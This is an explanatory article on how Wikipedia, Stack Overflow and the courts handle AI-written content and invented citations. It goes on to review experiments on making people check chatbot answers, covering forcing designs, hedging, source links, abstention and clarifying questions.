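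## Rules on AI-written content: Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the courts

On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia banned using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to write or rewrite its articles. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned AI-written answers in December 2022. Courts have mostly let lawyers use AI but punished those whose filings cite cases that the AI invented.

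### Wikipedia's near-total ban

English Wikipedia's previous rule applied only to new articles that an AI wrote from scratch, while the new one also covers additions to existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the new rule and overwhelmingly supported it. As recently as 2023, editors considered a ban too harsh because AI could save them time.

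Workload helped to change their minds. Volunteers check each other's writing, and Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal agreement that writers will take enough care that nobody has to clean up after them. A chatbot upsets that agreement because it can produce an article with 30 footnotes in seconds, while somebody still has to open all 30 sources. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, more and more reports to administrators were about LLMs by early 2026, and editors "were being overwhelmed". In early March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, told Adair that such an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

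AI-written articles often cite real sources that don't support the text. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French documents that were off the subject, and the French one was about a different creature. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, said at an event described in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail at linking a particular claim to a particular source. A mismatched footnote may mislead readers more than a missing one, because it makes the claim look checked.

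The ban leaves editors several uses of AI.

| What an editor does with AI | English Wikipedia's rule |
|---|---|
| Generates a new article or paragraph | Prohibited |
| Rewrites existing text | Prohibited |
| Corrects spelling or splits a long sentence in their own writing | Allowed, if the editor reviews each change |
| Translates an article from another language's Wikipedia | Allowed, if the editor knows both languages and checks the result |
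| Asks for ideas, an outline or a critique | Allowed |

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models at first let editors use AI to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. Within about a week, editors narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The guideline's exception for translation is probably riskier. 404 Media has reported on AI translations that swapped one source for another or added paragraphs based on unrelated material.

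The German edition had already adopted a stricter rule in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors there may use AI to find errors, do research and translate. The Ukrainian edition followed in May with a rule much like the English one, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Some editors of the English edition want to go further. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, likes the spirit of the new English rule but thinks it isn't strict enough.

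### How editors enforce it

In practice, the ban mainly shifts the burden of proof. An editor who is nearly certain that an AI wrote a passage can remove it without finding a specific mistake, and anyone who wants it back has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. This saves a great deal of checking, but according to Wikipedia's information page, editors very often can't be that sure.

Writing style is not enough to justify sanctions, because some people write like chatbots. The guideline advises editors to check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and to look at the author's recent edits. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete obviously machine-made articles without the usual week of discussion. Few articles meet the technical conditions, however, and a high score from AI-detection software isn't sufficient evidence. People who repeatedly misuse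 AI risk a suspension or a permanent ban, which they can appeal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026).

Since 24 September 2026, one of Wikipedia's editing tools has warned people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. Editors can avoid the warning by retyping the text. But the warning may still reach the people who most need it, because in Liu and colleagues' planted-error experiment, participants who pasted more also tended to accept more of the chatbot's errors.

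The best evidence on whether such rules work comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia. It runs their edits through the AI detector Pangram and emails them if their text is flagged. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports 1,406 such alerts in half a year, 314 of them about live articles. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of students' text peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after the organisation began telling students never to paste in chatbot text and following up each alert.

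That is encouraging, but the decline began months before the March ban, and students also received training and personal emails. Some may also have learned to disguise AI text. For Wikipedia as a whole, Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 contained AI-written text. Repeating the study on articles from this autumn could show whether that share has fallen, but not whether the ban caused the change.

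### Stack Overflow's ban and its shrinking audience

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the chatbot's release because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, too few of them were correct. The answers also looked good and took almost no effort to produce, so the volunteers who had to read them closely couldn't keep up.

Kabir and colleagues later supported that judgment with a study of questions from Stack Overflow. ChatGPT answered 52% of them incorrectly, and the 12 programmers in the study overlooked the errors 39% of the time. At those rates, readers would miss an error in about one answer in five (0.52 × 0.39 = 0.20). The programmers still preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, partly because it was thorough and well written.

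Those numbers are for a chatbot from 2023. By 2026, the software company that doubled its output was able to use AI to write most of its code without reversing a larger share of the changes. Stack Overflow's original reason for its ban is therefore much weaker today, although experts still have to spend time finding plausible wrong answers.

The site announced the ban as temporary but later made it a standing policy. In May 2023, the company that owns Stack Overflow told moderators that they could no longer remove most posts they only suspected were written by AI, because it believed they were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June and returned in August, after the two sides agreed on what counted as evidence.

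Programmers posted roughly 100,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow in late 2022 and fewer than 10,000 by the end of 2025. The site had been declining before ChatGPT, but Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that links part of the fall to the chatbot. The ban may have kept the site's answers more reliable, but it couldn't help people who asked a chatbot directly. They got AI answers without other programmers' votes and comments to warn them about the bad ones.

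### Detecting AI text without accusing the wrong people

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research that people who use chatbots heavily can tell whether an AI wrote an article about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most of the articles they flag as AI-written can be human work if humans write most new articles. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, in line with the Princeton estimate, and a volunteer judges 90% of each kind correctly. The volunteer will flag 45 of the AI articles and 95 of the 950 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong.

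A detector that caught the same 45 but wrongly flagged only one human article in 1,000 would accuse about one innocent writer. The rate of false alarms therefore matters more than overall accuracy. Volunteers probably do better than the calculation implies, since they start with pages that already look suspicious and then check the sources.

Early AI detectors wrongly flagged some writers' work very often. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Some newer detectors are far better. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that Pangram wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or longer human texts, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged many human texts. When Wiki Education ran Pangram on years of old student work,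 it flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release.

Old essays are an easy test, however, because nobody had yet mixed their own sentences with a chatbot's. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text a detector misses, and it worries about "humanizers", programs that disguise AI writing. So a flag from a good detector is fairly strong evidence that an AI wrote the text, but no flag is only weak evidence that a person did.

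A New York school can suspend a student for undisclosed AI use, and a student who is falsely accused may have no way to prove who wrote an essay. Even when flagged text is AI-written, the student may not be the one who used AI. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some of her students' flagged text had come from AI-written passages already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing.

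Wiki Education asks an accused student to show the passage in the source that supports each claim. Text that passes can stay on Wikipedia, so a wrongly accused student loses some time but not a grade or a reputation. In practice, the rule depends on whether anyone checked the text rather than who wrote it, so accurate AI writing is allowed.

Flagged text also seems to contain real faults. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, said at the same event that he had always found some mismatch between flagged text and its sources. But students made such mistakes before ChatGPT, and a teacher who looks hard enough may find one in unflagged work too. To learn how much the flag helps in finding these mistakes, someone would have to check flagged and unflagged work without knowing which was which.

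### Courts and invented cases

Courts have less need to detect AI writing, because anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake.

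In June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, according to a review of such cases by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

The case did not deter other lawyers, although the programmer Simon Willison later recalled expecting that it would when it became public (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The last column below is calculated from the list's totals on different dates.

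| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew about twice as fast in early 2026 as in the second half of 2025, then at a steady pace. People have probably been using AI in more filings, so the share of those AI-assisted filings with invented cases may even be falling. Nobody knows, because the database leaves out filings in which AI made no mistakes and inventions that no court noticed. Its totals also depend on how quickly Charlotin hears of a decision, and it includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged.

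Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. But 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people without a lawyer. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, of which 64% involve people or companies representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Professional discipline doesn't apply to most people who represent themselves, and many of them have no legal library in which to check a chatbot's answer.

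### What the sanctions punish

Judges punish lawyers for failing to check their filings, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A lawyer who copied a false citation from a colleague's old brief would breach the same duty. In November 2026, a federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, one of them said he had received the brief only at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge fined only the other two.

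A ban on ChatGPT would miss many of these errors, because lawyers have also submitted false citations from specialised legal tools, including products from the publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI tools for legal research invented material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real legal documents before answering. The same article mentions a new court rule that requires filers, whether or not they used AI, to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

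A lawyer's conduct after the court finds the error also affects the penalty. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Masnick (2026) reports that in another case, lawyers caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

The penalties may be too small to make careless lawyers check. In American cases where lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, the brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and the court would notice it half the time. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75, well below the $300 cost of checking.

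Some lawyers lose far more than $3,000. One federal court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case as a punishment and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But no fine will persuade lawyers to check the cases an AI cites if they believe it never invents them.

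Invented cases also get past the judges and arbitrators who are supposed to catch them. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

Some documents, such as witness statements, are supposed to give a person's own account, so it matters who wrote the words even if every fact is right. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement tear-jerking enough to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

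### Whether labels help readers

Publishers could label AI-written text instead of banning it, and let readers decide how far to believe it. Altay and Gilardi tested such labels on headlines with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). People rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

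Labelling text as AI-generated makes readers more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. If 90 of 100 labelled statements are true, and the label leads readers to reject one in ten, whether true or false, they will reject nine true statements and one false one. Altay and Gilardi found that readers assumed AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. A label that also stated whether an editor had checked the text might therefore work better.

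In another study, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The arguments shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to this shift or to how accurate people thought the arguments were.

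The two results may differ because readers can judge an argument by its reasons but have little except the source to judge a headline by. A chatbot's answer usually comes with reasons too, so labeling it may do little to reduce overreliance. Labels also depend on writers being honest about using AI, and hardly any of the journal papers that He and Bu searched disclosed AI help with the writing.

### What writers can still do in private

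Content rules help readers most when they force somebody to open the source. A Wikipedia editor who believes a chatbot's false answer about a beetle and writes it up in their own words has obeyed the ban on AI-written text. The error will still reach readers unless someone checks the sentence against its citation. Judges also won't notice when a lawyer relies on a chatbot's poor advice about strategy but cites no invented cases.

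These rules therefore don't address most of a writer's own reliance on AI, though they may change it indirectly. Wiki Education is introducing an exercise in which students take a passage that Pangram flagged in a past student's work and try to find its claims in the cited source. It hopes that students who find that the source doesn't support the claims will stop trusting chatbots to write for them. If the exercise works, it will be because students practiced checking claims rather than because of the ban.

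Content rules also don't protect people who stop reading the publications that adopt them. The foundation that runs Wikipedia said in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8%, as chatbots answered more questions directly. Readers who switched to chatbots now get AI-written text, which Wikipedia's editors are trying to keep out of its articles.

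## Experiments on making people check

When people ask a chatbot directly, no editor or judge checks the answer before they see it. Researchers have therefore tried changing how people receive answers, so that they reject more of the wrong ones and still benefit from the right ones.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. They target automation bias by giving people an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions, in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The ordinary designs used for comparison showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

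The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it picked a wrong one, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. On those questions, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

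Across all the questions, forcing barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, compared with 56% without it). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. That drop is an estimate and could be due to chance, but something must have offset the gain in accuracy on the questions where the AI was wrong.

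People rated the forcing designs as more complex, though not as more mentally demanding. They handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

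Having people decide first is also the usual way to measure reliance. If that step makes people more careful, studies that use it understate how often people accept wrong answers in daily life, where nobody requires it.

### How a warning can lower accuracy

A measure can cut overreliance and still leave people with fewer right answers. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a chatbot adds a warning to every answer. The warning lowers the share of right answers a user accepts from 90% to 80%, and the share of wrong answers the user accepts from 80% to 40%, which halves the overreliance rate. Suppose also that a user who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one, and that a user who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one half the time.

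| Illustrative results for 100 questions | AI right on 90 | AI right on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| User's right answers without the warning | 82 | 50 |
| User's right answers with the warning | 75 | 55 |

With the more accurate AI, the warning makes the user reject nine right answers and correct only two additional wrong ones. With the less accurate AI, it makes the user reject five right answers and correct ten additional wrong ones.

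Researchers often use an AI that is wrong a quarter or half of the time, because they need enough errors to study. Their experiments can therefore make an intervention look more effective than it would be in everyday use. If the estimates for cognitive forcing are right, it would lower people's accuracy from about 66% to 63% with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

This problem grows as AI improves. If the chatbot in the example were right on 98 questions, the user would lose about ten right answers because of the warning and gain less than half of one. It makes more sense to slow people down only when the AI is likely to be wrong or a mistake would be serious. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

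*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject right answers more often.

### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation should help people catch errors if it makes checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this part of their cost-benefit account with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a path led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

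On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route didn't clearly change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and solved more mazes overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, presumably because following them took too much effort. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

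A chatbot's explanation is usually harder to check than a line on a maze, because it contains more claims that could also be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested such explanations and links to sources with 308 people answering difficult yes-or-no questions.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Average time when the AI was wrong |
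|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Explanations alone made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they increased overreliance. Accuracy rose 11.0 points on questions the AI got right and fell 4.6 points on those it got wrong, so explanations would raise overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 30% of the time. Explanations of this kind are a poor safeguard against wrong answers, but they can still help people who use a good chatbot, because most of its answers are right.

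Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is about half. People answered more accurately when a wrong explanation contained a contradiction. A reader can spot this kind of mistake, like the route through the wall, without looking anything up. However, only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations had one, and the researchers had not placed them at random, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

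### Links to sources

Links to sources worked better than explanations in this experiment. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This made people more accurate in both cases, but they took about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones.

People still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a link for only about 28% of the answers that came with links alone. Some people took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. When the AI was wrong, people who saw links were right only 32% of the time, but they were more confident in their final answers than people who saw none.

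The sources in the experiment were also unusually good. They were real and relevant, and most of what the researchers checked in them was accurate, so a person who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Everyday links can be worse, as Oumi found with Google's AI summaries. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they did little to support the answer, so poor links could increase overreliance.

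Even good sources don't help much if comparing them with the answer is tedious. In a pilot study reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only 1 of 21 people identified a factual error in an answer, even though the answer's own source contradicted it. Warren and colleagues report that people often don't open links to other websites, but engage more with sources when the evidence appears beside the answer, for example in a drop-down panel. This fits the maze results, because evidence beside the answer takes less effort to check.

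### Saying "I'm not sure"

If an AI that sounds confident makes people more confident, one that sounds less certain should make them more careful. Kim and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. For one group, it began half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

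People in that group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people whose AI never hedged. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. These averages imply that hedging cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted from about 67% to 52%, and that people accepted nearly all the right answers either way. These estimates are rough because the averages come from a statistical model.

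This result is surprisingly good, given that the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check, as participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But people without any AI scored 74.2%, so hedging only brought AI users back to about the score they would have had without it.

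People who saw first-person hedges took no longer than those who saw none, but they were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems", didn't reduce this willingness, but its effects on agreement and accuracy were smaller and could be due to chance.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test in which people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A chatbot that used the first phrase too often would lead people to reject most of its right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

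Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels by showing 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. A high-confidence label raised the answer's perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with the advice.

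People also disagree about what an AI's confidence means. In the same researchers' interviews, some participants took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

A more detailed approach is to explain in words why the AI is unsure. For example, a reader who learns that two pieces of evidence conflict knows what to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents a method for explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which could give people unjustified confidence. Researchers therefore need to test whether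 these explanations reflect how the model reached its answer and whether they help people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

Hedging would be most useful if an AI hedged mainly when it was wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models could not do this reliably. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* nevertheless recommends first-person hedges to designers. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a product's users.

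### An AI that declines to answer

An AI can also protect people without requiring them to check anything, by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI that gets 10 of 100 questions wrong declines to answer 20 of them, including 6 of those 10. A user who accepts 80% of its errors would then accept about 3 instead of 8, but would lose 14 right answers. The effect is like banning use of the AI for only the riskiest questions.

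*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use an AI's advice when it sometimes declines to give any. The researchers had 455 people make eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers had told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose those two decisions at random.

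Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, those whose AI had sometimes declined to give advice switched to its suggestion 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The people with the highest self-ratings also found the task less of a burden when the AI sometimes declined to give advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that having less advice to weigh kept these people willing to consider it.

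This experiment used only correct advice, so it can't show whether people would also accept more wrong answers from an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. It is better evidence about underreliance. People who think they know a subject well may ignore good advice when they get it constantly, and may keep paying attention if the AI sometimes gives no advice.

### Questions that make people check less

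Some chatbots now ask users about their preferences before answering. These questions are meant to improve the answer, but they can also make people less careful with it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. Half the participants first answered two questions about what they wanted.

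| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so they were no better at telling the two apart. Accepting more right answers was partly a benefit, because the answers matched their preferences and they had less to change.

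The questions misled people most on the topics they covered. People accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. In one scenario, the buyer of a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves and followed that preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the assistant had already dealt with the topics it asked about. People may instead read a recommendation less critically when it follows their own wishes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

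General trust in the assistant did not clearly change, but people who had answered questions felt it understood them better and saw less need to double-check. A company that measured only satisfaction and trust would consider the feature a success and miss that people accepted more errors.

After the experiment, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the mistake had kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had suspected a problem without identifying it had kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These answers rely on memory and may be unreliable, but they suggest that vague doubt does little to stop people from accepting a mistake, and that a warning has to help them find it.

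### Teaching people to check

Lessons in AI literacy are meant to improve users' judgment of when a chatbot is likely to be wrong, without changing the chatbot itself. None of the experiments above tested such a course, so they give only indirect evidence about whether one would work.

That evidence suggests that telling people AI makes mistakes is not enough to make them check its answers. All the participants in the maze experiments practised with the AI first, got immediate feedback and saw it make mistakes. When they saw only its suggestions, they still accepted more wrong ones on medium mazes than on easy ones, which fits the idea that the effort of checking mattered more than knowing the AI made mistakes. In the clarifying-question experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, yet many accepted answers that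 broke a requirement displayed beside them.

Having people practice finding particular kinds of error may work better. They could compare an answer with each requirement or look for a claim in its cited source. Lessons could also teach people what a confidence percentage means. New York's high schools could test this, since every student must take two lessons on AI this year. If some classes took the lessons first, researchers could then give all the students a chatbot with planted errors and compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. A second test months later would show whether the lessons had a lasting effect.

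### How these measures compare with bans

Cognitive forcing, first-person hedging and links to sources each stopped people from accepting one to two of every ten wrong answers. A ban that halved people's use of AI would prevent more errors than that, but people would also lose half of the AI's right answers. For an adult who wants accurate information, links to sources look better than a ban because they helped people whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

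These experiments measured how well people used the AI, but none tested what they could do without it afterwards, which matters for beginners who need practice. A student who carefully checks a correct solution may still miss the practice of working it out. Tutors that give hints come closer to solving this problem.

Nobody knows how long the benefits last. Most of these experiments took about 15 to 20 minutes, and after a few weeks people might learn to click past a warning or stop noticing when the AI expresses uncertainty. A ban can also weaken as people find ways around it, but a warning may be easier to avoid, since a user who is tired of it may only need to change a setting. Many experienced users of Claude Code, for example, have switched off its requests for permission, although some of them may supervise it well in other ways.

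Most of the measures tested here depend on the company that designs the chatbot, whereas schools, employers and publishers can impose a ban themselves. The company may have commercial reasons not to adopt these measures. Companies already use clarifying questions, which made people more satisfied but less careful. People were more accurate when the system hedged in the first person, but they were also less willing to use it, so a company that adopted such hedging alone could lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounded more confident.

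Large buyers could change that. A school district or an employer that chooses software for thousands of people can ask for a design that shows evidence beside each answer or makes users commit to their own answer first, and can stop users from switching it off. It could also ask the supplier how many right answers users reject because of the design. But as with the school moratoria, it would have no control over what people use on their own phones.
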